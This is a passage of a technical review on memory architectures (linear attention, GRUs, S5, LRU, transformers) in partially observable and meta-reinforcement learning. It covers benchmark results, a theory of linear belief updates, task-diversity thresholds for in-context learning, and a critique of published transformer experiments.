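With a hidden board in Mine Sweeper, linear attention scored 0.18 less than the GRU. Its observability gap was 0.08, about the same as the GRU's 0.07, so the GRU led by almost as much when the whole board was visible. Linear attention also failed completely in Navigator, a path-finding game, with the whole map visible, even though its network had a direct connection that let the policy bypass the memory. In Skittles, it matched the GRU when the obstacles stayed visible but fell well behind when they flickered, so the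 memory was the problem there. Skittles requires only a short stretch of recent history, which linear attention handles badly because it adds each step to a sum without discounting old ones.

Averaged over all the games, every memory model had a negative bias. Gated DeltaNet and a simplified GRU earned nearly the same reward on the hidden versions, 0.469 and 0.471, because Gated DeltaNet's gap was 0.090 smaller but its bias was 0.091 worse. In Tetris, the network without memory earned between −0.21 and −0.57 depending on difficulty, while every memory model earned about −0.99.

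Wang and colleagues varied the number of layers and the size of the state on two of the games. More layers tended to worsen the bias, while a larger state tended to narrow the gap. These results are consistent with those from POPGym, where linear attention had a tiny state and did poorly in mazes that need no memory.

They declined to name a best model. The LRU had the highest overall reward, but they matched the models by state size and could equally have matched them by number of weights or training time, which might have changed the order. The softmax transformer was also at a disadvantage because it could not carry its context from one training stretch to the next, while the recurrent models could carry their states. Its low scores are therefore weak evidence against full attention over a whole episode.

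The same study found that the models' memories retain irrelevant information. In a fully visible game, the estimated value of an action should depend only on the current screen. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly it responded to each earlier screen, and in all models and games the first two-thirds of an episode had a substantial influence. When they added noise to a single past screen in the cart-pole, an LRU agent could still choose a different action 50 or 100 steps later. Linear attention and the softmax transformer were also sensitive to such noise. An unfamiliar observation early in a long episode may therefore affect an agent's behavior long after it has stopped being relevant.

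### Why a linear update can be enough

The ideal memory update is not linear, so the strong results of S5 and the LRU need an explanation. A separate team, the Lu and colleagues who studied parity, proved that an agent able to solve every POMDP could recognize any pattern that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. Under a standard but unproved assumption about parallel circuits, some of these patterns cannot be recognized at every length by any transformer of fixed depth and reasonable width and precision. Pure recall belongs to the easiest class, which transformers handle well. They have difficulty tracking a state that keeps changing, and for this Lu and colleagues recommended linear recurrent networks such as the LRU.

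Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when a linear update can track such a state. The agent needs the probability of each hidden state given its history. Let $w_t$ hold the logarithms of these probabilities, up to a constant. Bayes's rule gives

$$w_t = \log\!\big(T \exp(w_{t-1})\big) + \log e(o_t),$$

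where $T$ contains the probabilities of moving between states and $e(o_t)$ the probability of the current observation in each state. The first term is not linear in general. But if every state leads to exactly one other state, and no two lead to the same one, $T$ merely reorders the entries. The logarithm and exponential then cancel, leaving $w_t = P w_{t-1} + \log e(o_t)$, where $P$ is the reordering. This is a linear recurrence of the kind S5 uses. If the agent's actions affect the state, $P$ has to depend on the last action.

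Suppose a hidden lamp switches between red and green at every step, and a sensor reads its colour correctly nine times out of ten. Each reading adds $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$ to the log-odds of the colour it reports. After the readings red, green, red and green, a memory that keeps one total per colour and swaps the two before adding each reading has log-odds of 8.8 for green, or 6,561 to 1. A plain sum has log-odds of zero, because the two reds cancel the two greens. Plain linear attention adds without swapping, so it fits the theorem directly only when the hidden state never changes, as with the identity of a task in meta-RL. For the lamp, it would have to use the step number to undo the swaps.

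If the lamp sometimes fails to switch, all the evidence from before the failure points to the wrong colour, and the memory has to discount it:

$$w_t = (1-\delta) P w_{t-1} + \delta \log e(o_t).$$

Zhao and colleagues prove that when such failures have a small probability $\varepsilon$, a suitable $\delta$ keeps the long-run rate of wrong guesses on the order of $\varepsilon \log(1/\varepsilon)$, the same order as the best nonlinear method. In their simulation of a two-state system like this one, $\delta = 0.7/\log(1/\varepsilon)$ worked well. With one failure in a hundred steps, $\delta$ is 0.15, so a reading loses about half its weight in four steps. The result gives a reason why Morad and colleagues found forgetting so useful, and it implies that memory should fade more slowly in more predictable environments.

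They also trained PPO agents, with eight runs each, on a ring of 12 positions where moves sometimes slip and the agent observes only which of four beacons seems strongest. Agents with a linear memory of 12 numbers, built from knowledge of the environment, quickly learned a strong policy. An S5 memory that had to learn its own update needed 256 numbers to match a trained version of the 12-number design. Both came close to the hand-built memory but fell short of it.

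The theory covers only environments that are almost deterministic. Zhao and colleagues argue that memory helps little in very random ones, giving the example of a two-state system whose next state is a coin flip. Many environments fall between these extremes and are too random for the proof to apply, though still regular enough for the past to matter.

Their construction also needs one memory entry for every possible hidden state. They cite Repeat Previous as a suitable task, but if the state includes the last ten cards, with four possible values each, there are $4^{10}$ combinations, over a million. S5 solved the hard version with four layers of 256 entries, so it must use a more compact method than the proof's.

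## How many training tasks in-context learning needs

The benchmarks in the previous section mostly test an agent in the environment where it trained. Meta-RL tests it on new tasks, so its performance also depends on how many tasks it trained on. A task distribution is small if it contains few distinct tasks, however many episodes the agent plays in each. The two-door maze, for example, has only two tasks.

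### Memorising the tasks, or not learning them at all

Suppose a maze has ten doors, a different door is correct in each task, and the agent trains only on tasks where the answer is door 1, 2 or 3. It may learn to try only those three doors, so it does well on the training tasks but never finds door 7. This is task memorisation. Alternatively, the agent may still be opening doors at random when its training steps run out, which is training failure.

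An agent that memorises scores high on its training tasks and low on new ones, while an agent whose training failed scores low on both. Neither score alone shows whether an agent has memorised. The gap between the two scores doesn't reveal failed training, because an agent that is equally bad at everything has no gap. Memorisation does no harm if the agent will only ever be given its training tasks, as in the two-door maze.

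*Small transformer architectures for task switching* (Gros, 2025) reports a training failure in supervised learning. A model reads a stream of numbers and predicts the next one, while occasional control symbols change the rule, for instance from adding 1 to adding the last two numbers. With four control symbols, a standard transformer with 240,000 weights got 45 percent of the numbers right, compared with about 6 percent for guessing. An LSTM and a plain feed-forward network, both much larger, did about as badly, so the problem was not specific to attention. Training was easier with fewer rules, and the transformer got 80 to 84 percent right with only two of the symbols.

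Training can also fail when there are too few tasks, though the known example depends on an unusual design. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plots scores on training tasks and new tasks separately for several planning agents, with 20 runs per point. Some agents trained on a single task scored poorly even on that task, probably because one of their components has to separate a task's fixed context from everything else, and with one task there is no other context to compare.

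### Linear regression in context

The most exact account of task memorisation comes from Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*. (This is a third team led by a Lu, separate from those behind the S5 and parity studies.) Their task is linear regression. A sequence contains $\ell$ pairs of an input $x_i$, a vector with $d$ entries, and an output

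$$y_i = x_i \cdot w + \epsilon_i,$$

followed by one more input, whose output the model has to predict. The vector $w$ is the task. It stays the same within a sequence, and the model has to work it out from the pairs. The noise $\epsilon_i$ has variance $\rho$, and the inputs are scaled so that the signal $x_i \cdot w$ has a variance of about 1. There are $k$ training tasks, drawn at random once, and each of the $n$ training sequences uses one of them.

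The model is a single layer of linear attention without a denominator. Leaving out one small term, its prediction simplifies to

$$\hat y = x_{\ell+1}^\top \, \Gamma \, \hat w, \qquad \hat w = \frac{d}{\ell} \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} y_i x_i .$$

The sum is the running sum of linear attention, with the inputs as keys and the outputs as values. With enough pairs, $\hat w$ approaches $w$, so the state doesn't need to store individual pairs and its fixed size doesn't limit capacity here. Training only has to find the matrix $\Gamma$, which has about $d^2$ entries. If $\Gamma$ leaves its input unchanged, the model can solve any task given a long enough sequence.

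Suppose $d = 3$ and the two training tasks are (1,0,0) and (0,1,0). Training teaches $\Gamma$ to pass on the first two entries of $\hat w$ but not the third, because that entry is zero in every training task apart from noise. Given the new task (2,3,4), the model then behaves as if the task were (2,3,0). A third training task, (0,0,1), would fix this. Even without it, the model can solve (2,3,0), which it never trained on, because it has learned the two directions its training tasks cover rather than a list of two tasks.

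### The transition at one task per dimension

Random task vectors cover one new direction each until there are $d$ of them. The important ratio is therefore

$$\kappa = \frac{k}{d},$$

and when $\kappa$ is below 1, a share $1-\kappa$ of a new task lies in directions that training never covered. Lu and colleagues calculate two errors for the trained model: $e_{\text{ICL}}$, its mean squared error on new tasks, and $e_{\text{IDG}}$, its error on fresh sequences from the training tasks. Their measure of memorisation is the difference, $g_{\text{task}} = e_{\text{ICL}} - e_{\text{IDG}}$. As both the number of training sequences and their length become large, it approaches

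$$g_{\text{task}} = \begin{cases} (1-\kappa)\left(1 + \dfrac{\rho}{1+\rho}\,c^*\right) & \kappa < 1 \\[2mm] 0 & \kappa > 1. \end{cases}$$

The constant $c^*$ is a ratio between the number of sequences, measured as $\tau = n/d^2$, and their length, measured as $\alpha = \ell/d$. Lu and colleagues define it as $\tau/\alpha$, but their general formula for the error gives this result with $\alpha/\tau$ instead. The two definitions agree at $c^* = 1$. *Solvable Model of In-Context Learning Using Linear Attention* (Letey, 2025) presents this case for general readers.

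Take $c^* = 1$ and $\rho = 1$, so that the noise is as strong as the signal. With half as many tasks as dimensions, $\kappa = 0.5$ and

$$g_{\text{task}} = 0.5 \times (1 + 0.5 \times 1) = 0.75 .$$

Of this, 0.5 comes from the half of each new task that the model ignores. The other 0.25 comes from random noise that $\Gamma$ has fitted in the uncovered directions, which causes errors when a new task has a component there. With twice as many tasks as dimensions, $\kappa = 2$ and the difference is 0. For $d = 100$, these cases correspond to 50 and 200 training tasks.

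The difference measures how much worse the model does on new tasks than on old ones, but not whether it does well on either. The table therefore also gives the errors, calculated from the same theory for $\rho = 1$. Noise makes 1 the lowest possible error, and a model that always predicts zero has an error of 2.

| Training data | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
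| Half as many tasks as dimensions, many long sequences | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| Twice as many tasks as dimensions, many long sequences | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unlimited tasks, long sequences, but only $d^2/2$ of them | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0 |

The top row shows task memorisation, and the bottom row shows training failure caused by too few sequences rather than too few tasks. The model in the bottom row does worse than one that ignores its input, yet its $g_{\text{task}}$ is as good as the middle row's. Without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the error grows without limit as the number of sequences approaches $d^2$, the number of weights, and then falls again.

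### Comparison with a perfect memoriser

To judge whether one task per dimension is a lot, Lu and colleagues compare the model with an estimator that knows the training tasks exactly and assumes that every sequence comes from one of them. It gives each stored task $w_j$ a weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2\rho} \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} (y_i - w_j \cdot x_i)^2\right)$$

and averages the stored tasks with those weights. This is the posterior over tasks, and no method can do better on the training distribution. On new tasks it does badly, because it can only return a mixture of what it has stored. For random tasks, the number it would have to store before some stored task lay close to any new one grows exponentially with $d$. The gap $g_{\text{task}}$ of linear attention, by contrast, shrinks in proportion to $1/\kappa$ once there are many tasks.

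Linear attention therefore generalises from relatively few tasks in this setting. Letey calls it an "extremely efficient task generalizer". The comparison favours it somewhat, since a memoriser does poorly on new tasks by construction. The architecture also suits the problem unusually well because, with inputs spread evenly in all directions, a running sum already contains an estimate of the answer, and a model with $\Gamma$ fixed in advance would need no training tasks. Lu and colleagues point out that such a model should do well on long sequences, but poorly if the inputs varied more in some directions than in others.

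They also tested two-block softmax transformers with feed-forward layers, in 20, 40 and 80 dimensions. The gap again fell towards zero as the number of tasks approached the number of dimensions, and it did so with somewhat fewer tasks than in the linear model. Some steps in the theory are heuristic, though the simulations match it closely. The theory assumes that the model trains to completion on a fixed set of sequences, whereas language models mostly see fresh data at every update.

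### The first thresholds

The idea of a task-diversity threshold predates this theory. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained softmax transformers on eight-dimensional regression, varying only the number of tasks. With up to about 64 tasks, the transformer behaved like the perfect memoriser. With more, it began to beat the memoriser on new tasks, and with $2^{15}$ it matched ridge regression, the best method for new tasks.

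They put the threshold between $2^{14}$ and $2^{15}$ tasks, or 16,384 to 32,768. For 16 and 32 dimensions it was roughly $2^{15}$ and $2^{16}$, so it grew in proportion to the dimension, as in the later theory. But the measured threshold was about 2,000 tasks per dimension, while the theory's is one task per dimension.

Most of the discrepancy probably comes from different definitions of "threshold". Raventós and colleagues define it as the number of tasks above which further training moves the model towards ridge regression instead of towards the memoriser. This is a much stricter test than beating the memoriser, which their transformer already did with 1,024 tasks. They also trained for far longer, on 128 million sequences, or about 7,800 for each of 16,384 tasks. A large network that sees the same tasks so often has the capacity to memorise them, and doing so reduces its training loss.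 A smaller transformer had a threshold of only $2^{11}$ to $2^{12}$ tasks. Penalising large weights also lowered the threshold, although the models then made larger errors.

Below the threshold, the smaller transformer first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it with more training. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) finds a similar effect in theory: with few training prompts, the model memorises them perfectly while further training worsens its performance on new ones. A model that scores poorly on new tasks at the end of a long run may therefore have scored better earlier.

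Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, had already found a transition in image classification. They made thousands of tasks from one set of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels with a random matrix and shuffling the labels. With few tasks, the transformer memorised them all and its accuracy did not change over a sequence. With more, its accuracy improved as it read further examples, but only on training tasks, because it was using the examples to identify which known task it was in. It learned to learn new tasks only when trained on at least 8,192, and it then also worked on pictures of clothing. In meta-RL, too, an agent whose reward rises from episode to episode may only be recognising a familiar task.

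Their experiments also produced training failures when there were many tasks. The training loss often stayed almost flat for a long time, 35,000 updates in one case, before it dropped. More tasks made this plateau longer and larger batches made it shorter. After 50,000 updates, a run had memorised its tasks, learned to generalise or was still on the plateau, depending on the number of tasks and the batch size. The plateau disappeared when part of every batch used the same label order, which gave the network something easy to memorise. In this experiment, a small set of tasks was easier to train on but led to memorisation.

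Kirsch and colleagues also compared architectures and found that how well a model learned new tasks depended much more on the size of its memory than on its number of weights. After 99 examples of a new digit task, the transformer classified 74 percent of digits correctly and an LSTM 25 percent. This helps to explain why a model with a small fixed state might fall behind on new tasks even after training on enough tasks.

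The number of training tasks is also not enough to predict whether a model will generalise, because many tasks from one narrow region can leave it as specialised as a few would. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) draws the training tasks from a cap on a sphere and tests on tasks from the opposite side. Transformers generalised to these only when the cap extended about 120 degrees from its centre, covering well over half of the sphere, and this angle hardly changed with the dimension.

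### Architectures that can memorise or infer

The regression results don't show whether linear attention is more prone to memorising than other designs. Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, compared 13 architectures on a task where a model can use the prompt or memorise the answers. The model reads a series of labelled handwritten characters and has to label one more. In "bursty" prompts, that character appears three times earlier with its label, so the model can copy the label. It can also memorise the label, because each character keeps the same one throughout training. In all other prompts, the model has to rely on memorised labels.

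The test used two unfamiliar characters with arbitrary labels, so a model had to infer the answer from the prompt. Guessing would be right half the time. All the runs had nearly perfect training accuracy, so every low test score came from memorisation.

| Family | Learned to infer with half the prompts bursty | Learned to infer consistently with 90 percent bursty | Mostly memorised even with all prompts bursty |
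|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | Llama2 | GPT2 | |
| Related to linear attention | | RWKV | RetNet |
| State-space models and long convolutions | Hyena | Mamba, H3 | S4 |
| Recurrent networks | | | simple recurrent network, LSTM, GRU |
| Short convolutions | | | LightConv, DynamicConv |

RetNet, a form of linear attention whose state decays, learned to infer in only 2 of 108 runs. Yet in Lee and colleagues' other tests, where memorising was impossible, it was among the best and matched ridge regression. RWKV, which also descends from linear attention, behaved like the softmax models, so the results don't support a general verdict on linear attention. They do show that some architectures can infer but rarely do so when memorising also works. Nearly all of the 13 architectures inferred in their best run, and Lee and colleagues attribute the recurrent networks' success to lucky settings.

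The difference between Llama2 and GPT2 shows that softmax attention doesn't guarantee inference either. Lee and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how the models encode positions. Their experiment measures a preference but can't locate a threshold, because they did not vary the number of tasks.

### Bounds for efficient transformers

Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Ghost in the Kernel*, prove more general guarantees for linear transformers. Their setup draws $N$ tasks from a distribution over tasks, then a number of examples from each task. The model learns a function of the whole context and the query, and its error on new tasks falls at a rate that does not depend on the dimension of the input. They derive this from a regularity they observe in trained softmax models, where products of the attention weight matrices have only a few large components.

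A rate describes how quickly the error falls as data accumulate, not the number of tasks at which a particular model stops memorising, so it neither contradicts nor replaces the condition $\kappa > 1$. The model in the proof also has more elaborate feature maps than the ELU+1 version and no denominator. Liu and Zhou assume that training finds the weights with the lowest training error, and Lu and colleagues compute those weights directly. Neither theory can therefore explain a network that gets stuck during training, as Kirsch and colleagues' transformers did.

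Task diversity may also help with that. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that a model trained on diverse tasks first learns the structure they share and then learns their individual parts much faster. In contrast, Kirsch and colleagues saw plateaus lengthen, but their scrambled tasks had less structure in common.

### From regression to decisions

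The regression theory does not give the number of training tasks meta-RL needs, partly because the dimension $d$ has no obvious counterpart in a set of mazes. For example, ten doors could count as one unknown with ten values or as ten dimensions.

A regression model also doesn't have to look for information, since the pairs arrive whatever it predicts and each reveals a little more about $w$. In the ten-door maze, an agent that opens door 1 in every episode learns nothing after the first episode, however long its history grows. It has to learn to explore, and exploring helps only in later episodes.

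Sparse reward makes this harder. SplAgger's T-maze gives only four informative rewards per meta-episode. A barely trained agent that almost never reaches a reward has almost nothing to learn from. In tests by Najar and colleagues with long horizons and sparse rewards, the competing agents stayed far behind their METTA method on training tasks as well as new ones, which is the pattern of training failure. The researchers attribute part of this failure to one transformer agent repeating similar exploration.

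The closest theory for reinforcement learning avoids both problems. Xie, Chandra and colleagues (2026) prove in *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* that one layer of linear attention, applied repeatedly to its own output, can carry out temporal-difference learning, a standard way of estimating future reward. The error falls quickly with each repetition to a floor set by the length of the history. The history is a single run in which each state depends on the last, so it provides less information than the same number of independent examples. But the model only estimates how good a fixed policy is and never chooses an action. The proof also doesn't establish how many training tasks the model needs to learn suitable weights.

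A third difference is that an agent's training data depend on its own policy. Supervised pretraining avoids this by training the network to imitate recorded runs of a known learning algorithm, and the regression results carry over best to that case. In reinforcement pretraining, which includes RL², the agent learns from the rewards of its own actions, so a poor policy produces poor data.

*Connect the Dots* (2026) proves how this can lead to memorisation in a problem with two contexts and two actions. A standard policy-gradient algorithm learns to use the context if both contexts are about equally common, but if one dominates, the agent learns a fixed preference for one action and does badly when the balance changes. For example, if the left door is correct in 90 percent of training mazes, an agent that always goes left is right 90 percent of the time without remembering the signal. Adding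 more left-door mazes would only strengthen that preference.

Experiments on diversity in sequential environments are recent, and they are becoming better controlled. *Context and Diversity Matter* (2025) studies networks that learn to predict an environment's next observation. It tests them separately on familiar and unfamiliar variants of the cart-pole, and it fixes the total training data at 25.6 million steps so that the amount of data doesn't affect the comparison. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) trains agents on one task distribution after another. A little diversity helped them learn the next distribution, but a lot made it harder.

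## Transformers on small sets of tasks in meta-reinforcement learning

Whether transformers need many training tasks in meta-RL must therefore be tested in experiments with agents. One of the few direct negative reports is in SplAgger, where Beck and colleagues report "difficulty learning on our domains" in limited experiments with fast approximations of attention, citing linear attention as the example. The appendix they refer to describes one experiment on one domain.

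### What SplAgger was built to do

The transformer was a side experiment in a study of other memories. SplAgger's own memory combines a recurrent network with a running maximum:

1. A GRU reads each transition and outputs a vector $e_t$.
2. The network splits $e_t$ into two halves and passes the first half on unchanged.
3. The second half enters a running maximum, $m_t = \max(m_{t-1}, e_t^{(2)})$, taken entry by entry.
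4. A hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network, turns the first half and $m_t$ into the weights of the policy.

The maximum ignores order and does not decay over time, while the GRU can keep track of order. In a T-maze, the GRU can output a high value in one entry when the signal points left, and the maximum keeps that value until the agent reaches the door, provided no later value in that entry is higher.

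Beck and colleagues took the split and the maximum from an earlier design called AMRL. During training, AMRL replaces the gradient of the maximum with that of a plain sum so that early steps keep their full influence, while SplAgger uses the true gradient. On the Planning Game, a version of SplAgger without the GRU earned almost no reward with AMRL's altered gradient but learned the task with the true one. Beck and colleagues attribute the failure to weight gradients that grow with the length of the history.

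SplAgger slightly outperformed the other methods on Cheetah-Dir, where a simulated robot must run forwards or backwards, and matched them on Walker, where a two-legged robot's physics varies. It earned the highest returns on two memory tests, T-LS and MC-LS. T-LS is the T-maze described earlier. MC-LS is a Minecraft-style walk through 16 rooms in which a colour shown at the start determines the correct final turn.

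### One transformer on one maze

Beck and colleagues ran the transformer only on T-LS, the only experiment where its running time was "not entirely prohibitive". Over the four 100-step episodes of a meta-episode, an agent that uses the signal earns 16, and one that guesses earns 2 on average. The transformer did not learn within the allotted frames, and SplAgger did far better.

Beck and colleagues do not say whether this transformer used softmax or linear attention. Their concern about running time fits softmax better, because linear attention is meant to avoid long running times. If it used softmax, the appendix contains no evidence about fast approximations. They also don't report the number of layers, the position encoding or the initialization method.

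Beck and colleagues tuned "each baseline" over five learning rates, from 0.003 down to 0.00003, with three seeds (independent runs with different random numbers). The main text lists four baselines, and the transformer is not one of them, so it may have been tuned over all five learning rates or run with only one. They state that every plot, which includes the transformer's, shows a 68 percent confidence interval. Even a well-calibrated 68 percent interval misses the true average about one time in three, and three seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread.

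Beck's doctoral thesis, *Representations in Zero-Shot Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025), has an appendix called "Transformer Results" for its chapter on sequence models. That chapter's other appendices closely match SplAgger's, so the transformer results are probably from the same run as SplAgger's and not a second piece of evidence.

### A training failure, with no test of the number of tasks

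The transformer fails in training on T-LS. The environment has two doors, so it has two tasks if the signal defines the task, as the colour does in MC-LS. The agent is trained and tested on both, so it could get a perfect score by memorising them.

Beck and colleagues never varied the number of tasks, so their experiment can't show that having few tasks caused the failure. Not all of their domains have few tasks. Cheetah-Dir and MC-LS have two each, but Walker draws 65 physical coefficients at random, so it has no fixed number of tasks. The nine states of the Planning Game have 9! = 362,880 arrangements, of which 40,320 are distinct because the grid wraps around and shifting a whole arrangement doesn't change the result of any move. Beck and colleagues did not run the transformer on any of these domains.

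The GRU did not learn T-LS within the allotted frames either, which suggests that the maze is hard for general-purpose memories, at least under this training set-up. The environment moves the agent down the corridor automatically, so the network has to learn from its four door choices what to store at the start of each corridor.

An untrained transformer that spreads its attention evenly gives the signal only a small share of the weight, but this may not explain its failure. Beck and colleagues calculate that a maximum also passes back an average of $1/t$ of the gradient to each of $t$ inputs, yet SplAgger, which uses a maximum, learned. Elsewhere, transformers and AGaLiTe's gated linear attention have learned T-mazes with corridors of more than 100 steps. The meta-RL tutorial that Beck also led notes that both recurrent networks and transformers can struggle to meta-learn simple rules. This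 fits the T-LS results better than a weakness specific to attention does.

A recurrent agent can fail because of how its policy uses the memory, rather than because of the memory itself. *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (Beck, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) compared two agents with recurrent memory. In the first, the policy received the recurrent state as an input. In the second, a hypernetwork turned the recurrent state into the policy's weights, starting from an initialization that gives the same policy for every history. In some environments the first agent failed to learn, while the second performed well. The second also matched or beat four more specialized methods on each of four simulated locomotion benchmarks, with five learning rates tried for each method and three seeds.

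### Attention that learned from few tasks

*Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (Melo, 2022) introduces TrMRL, a softmax transformer for meta-RL that learned from sets of tasks as small as T-LS. TrMRL takes a fixed window of recent transitions as input and trains with PPO on two episodes per task. Melo compared it with four other methods, including RL² and VariBAD, which infers a description of the task from experience. Each curve is an average over three seeds.

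AntDir has only two tasks, in which a simulated ant has to run either forwards or backwards, and TrMRL did about as well as VariBAD on them. ML1 trains a robot arm on 50 positions of an object and its goal, then tests it on 50 others. TrMRL was competitive there, though VariBAD did better at pushing an object. TrMRL learned best on a set of 45 manipulation tasks, but Melo evaluated the agents on the same tasks they were trained on. That result is evidence against the idea that transformers fail to train, but it doesn't show whether they memorise the training tasks.

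Melo attributes earlier failures of transformers in reinforcement learning to unstable updates at the start of training. TrMRL addresses this with T-Fixup, an initialization that shrinks the starting weights, more so in deeper networks. T-Fixup made no difference in a reaching task, where the reward measures the distance to the target at every step. It was crucial in a task where a simulated cheetah has to run at a hidden speed, because a bad early update could make the agent fall over and explore from there. Beck and colleagues report no such precaution, and a transformer without one might fail on T-LS regardless of the number of tasks.

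These benchmarks need much less memory than T-LS. On the cheetah task, TrMRL learned fastest with a window of five steps, and longer windows slowed training without changing the final score. The reaching task benefited from a window of 50. TrMRL is therefore good evidence that a transformer can train on two tasks, but it doesn't show that one can also carry a signal for 100 steps while doing so.

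The best evidence on linear attention comes from METTA. For memory within an episode, Najar and colleagues use a small network $f_M$ whose weights $M$ change at every step:

$$M_t = M_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla_M \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert f_M(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2 .$$

The network learns to return the value $v_t$ when given the key $k_t$. If $f_M$ multiplies by a matrix, this is the delta rule described earlier. At the end of each episode the agent stores a single summary vector, and in later episodes it uses softmax attention to read the stored summaries.

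In an ablation, Najar and colleagues replaced this memory with the linear transformer of Katharopoulos and colleagues, a GRU or Mamba, and kept everything else the same. On ML10, whose ten training tasks are each a family of robot-arm tasks, every version learned the training families. On new families, the linear transformer and the original memory did substantially better than the GRU and Mamba. Linear attention can therefore learn from a small set of task families and generalise to new ones.

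This evidence is limited, partly because the agent still had softmax attention across episodes. The ML10 agent can also observe its goal, so it only needs to recognise which family it is in, and turning off the original memory's updates made little difference there. The ten families also contain more than ten tasks in Melo's sense, because each includes many positions of objects and goals, so the number of tasks depends on the unit chosen.

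The softmax agents TrMRL and ECET fell far behind METTA on PointMaze, a sparse-reward test in a 7 × 7 maze with 100 training tasks and 24 new ones. The table shows how the agents explored after 1.5 million steps, averaged over five seeds. Overlap is the number of cells visited in both of two consecutive episodes, divided by the number visited in at least one of them.

| Agent | Share of the maze visited | Overlap between episodes | Steps per episode |
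|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 0.447 | 0.792 | 194.8 |
| ECET | 0.250 | 0.935 | 427.3 |
| TrMRL | 0.330 | 1.000 | 373.4 |

An overlap of 1.000 means that TrMRL visited the same cells in consecutive episodes. An agent would do this if its window didn't reach back to the previous episode, because it would have no record of where it had searched. Najar and colleagues ran the other methods with their default settings, and TrMRL's window is short by design. In their cost analysis, they treat TrMRL as attending to its whole history, but Melo's algorithm does not do this. The PointMaze result is therefore better evidence against short windows than against attention.

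In a timing test, TrMRL took 1.06 milliseconds per step with a context of 100 steps and 9.22 with 500, while METTA's memory took 2.16 at any length.

### Transformers that had a great many tasks

The Adaptive Agent, from *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023), is at the other extreme. DeepMind trained it in XLand, a simulated 3D world where each task combines a landscape with a game that has its own rules, some of them hidden. The single-player agent trained for 100 billion steps on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion. Its transformer had 169 million of the agent's 353 million weights. When given more attempts, the agent improved its score on more than 80 percent of 1,000 new tasks.

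Bauer and colleagues also compared this pool with one of 200 million tasks, using networks of the same size for both. The agents trained on the larger pool scored higher on new tasks, and the gap was wider for the larger network. They suggest that large networks overfit to the smaller pool. The comparison only reports scores on new tasks, so it can't separate memorisation from poorer training. It also uses one seed per setting and doesn't test pools of two, ten or a hundred tasks. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of work leading up to the agent, states that a larger pool always improves median performance, which is a strong conclusion to draw from two pool sizes.

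Training was hard even with a vast pool of tasks. Agents that drew tasks uniformly at random did much worse than agents with a curriculum that favoured tasks at the edge of their ability. In a multi-player version, a transformer with 265 million weights, trained from scratch for 22 billion frames, did worse than one with 23 million weights. It overtook the smaller network only when it also learned to imitate a smaller, already trained agent during its first 4 billion frames. A training failure on T-LS is therefore not a sign that two tasks were too few.

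Recurrence also did worse in the XLand comparison of memory architectures, which held total network size equal. A transformer adapted best, a recurrent network with an attention module recovered most of the transformer's performance, and a plain GRU could not adapt.

The next table puts the results in order of the number of training tasks.

| Agent and benchmark | Training tasks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
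| SplAgger's transformer on T-LS | 2, if the signal defines the task | Did not learn |
| TrMRL on AntDir | 2 | About as good as VariBAD |
| METTA with linear attention on ML10 | 10 families | Learned the training tasks and beat a GRU on new ones |
| TrMRL on 45 manipulation tasks | 45 | Best of five methods on the training tasks |
| TrMRL on ML1 | 50 | Competitive, but behind VariBAD at pushing |
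| TrMRL and ECET on PointMaze | 100 | Poor on training tasks and new ones |
| Adaptive Agent in XLand | 25 billion | Learned, with a curriculum and imitation of a smaller agent |

Success in the table does not rise with the number of tasks. The two settings with two tasks gave opposite results, and a set of 100 tasks gave a worse result than sets of 10, 45 and 50. The poor results occurred on tasks with sparse reward and information that the agent has to remember for a long time. But the rows also differ in training budget, stabilising methods and window length, so we can't conclude from the table that sparse reward or long memory was the cause.

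### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A direct test would vary the number of training tasks while keeping the architecture, memory length and number of training steps fixed. T-LS is poorly suited to this test because adding tasks means adding doors, which changes the difficulty. Guessing earns an average of 0.5 per episode with two doors, but −2.3 with ten doors and the same rewards.

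The Planning Game is more suitable because every layout has the same size and rewards. A researcher could train agents on 2, 8, 32 and so on up to 8,192 layouts, then test each agent on its training layouts and on 1,000 new ones. The new layouts must not be shifted copies of the training layouts, since those are the same task. The agents would use softmax attention, linear attention or a GRU, with the same number of weights and access to the whole meta-episode. One linear-attention head can store a 3 × 3 layout, so storage capacity would not decide the outcome.

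Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | Score on training layouts | Score on new layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Few tasks make transformers hard to train | Low with few layouts, then rises | Low with few layouts, then rises |
| Few tasks lead transformers to memorise | High throughout | Low with few layouts, then rises |
| Transformers are hard to train here with any number of tasks | Low throughout | Low throughout |

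If the GRU shows the same pattern as the transformers, the cause is not specific to attention.

With a fixed number of training steps, agents trained on more layouts practise less on each. In 100,000 meta-episodes, an agent would play each of two layouts 50,000 times, but each of 8,192 layouts only about 12 times. A second set of runs, with a fixed number of meta-episodes per layout, would show whether practice or variety matters. The researcher would also need to measure the score from the easier strategy of searching the grid again for every goal, because only a higher score shows that the agent has learned the layout.

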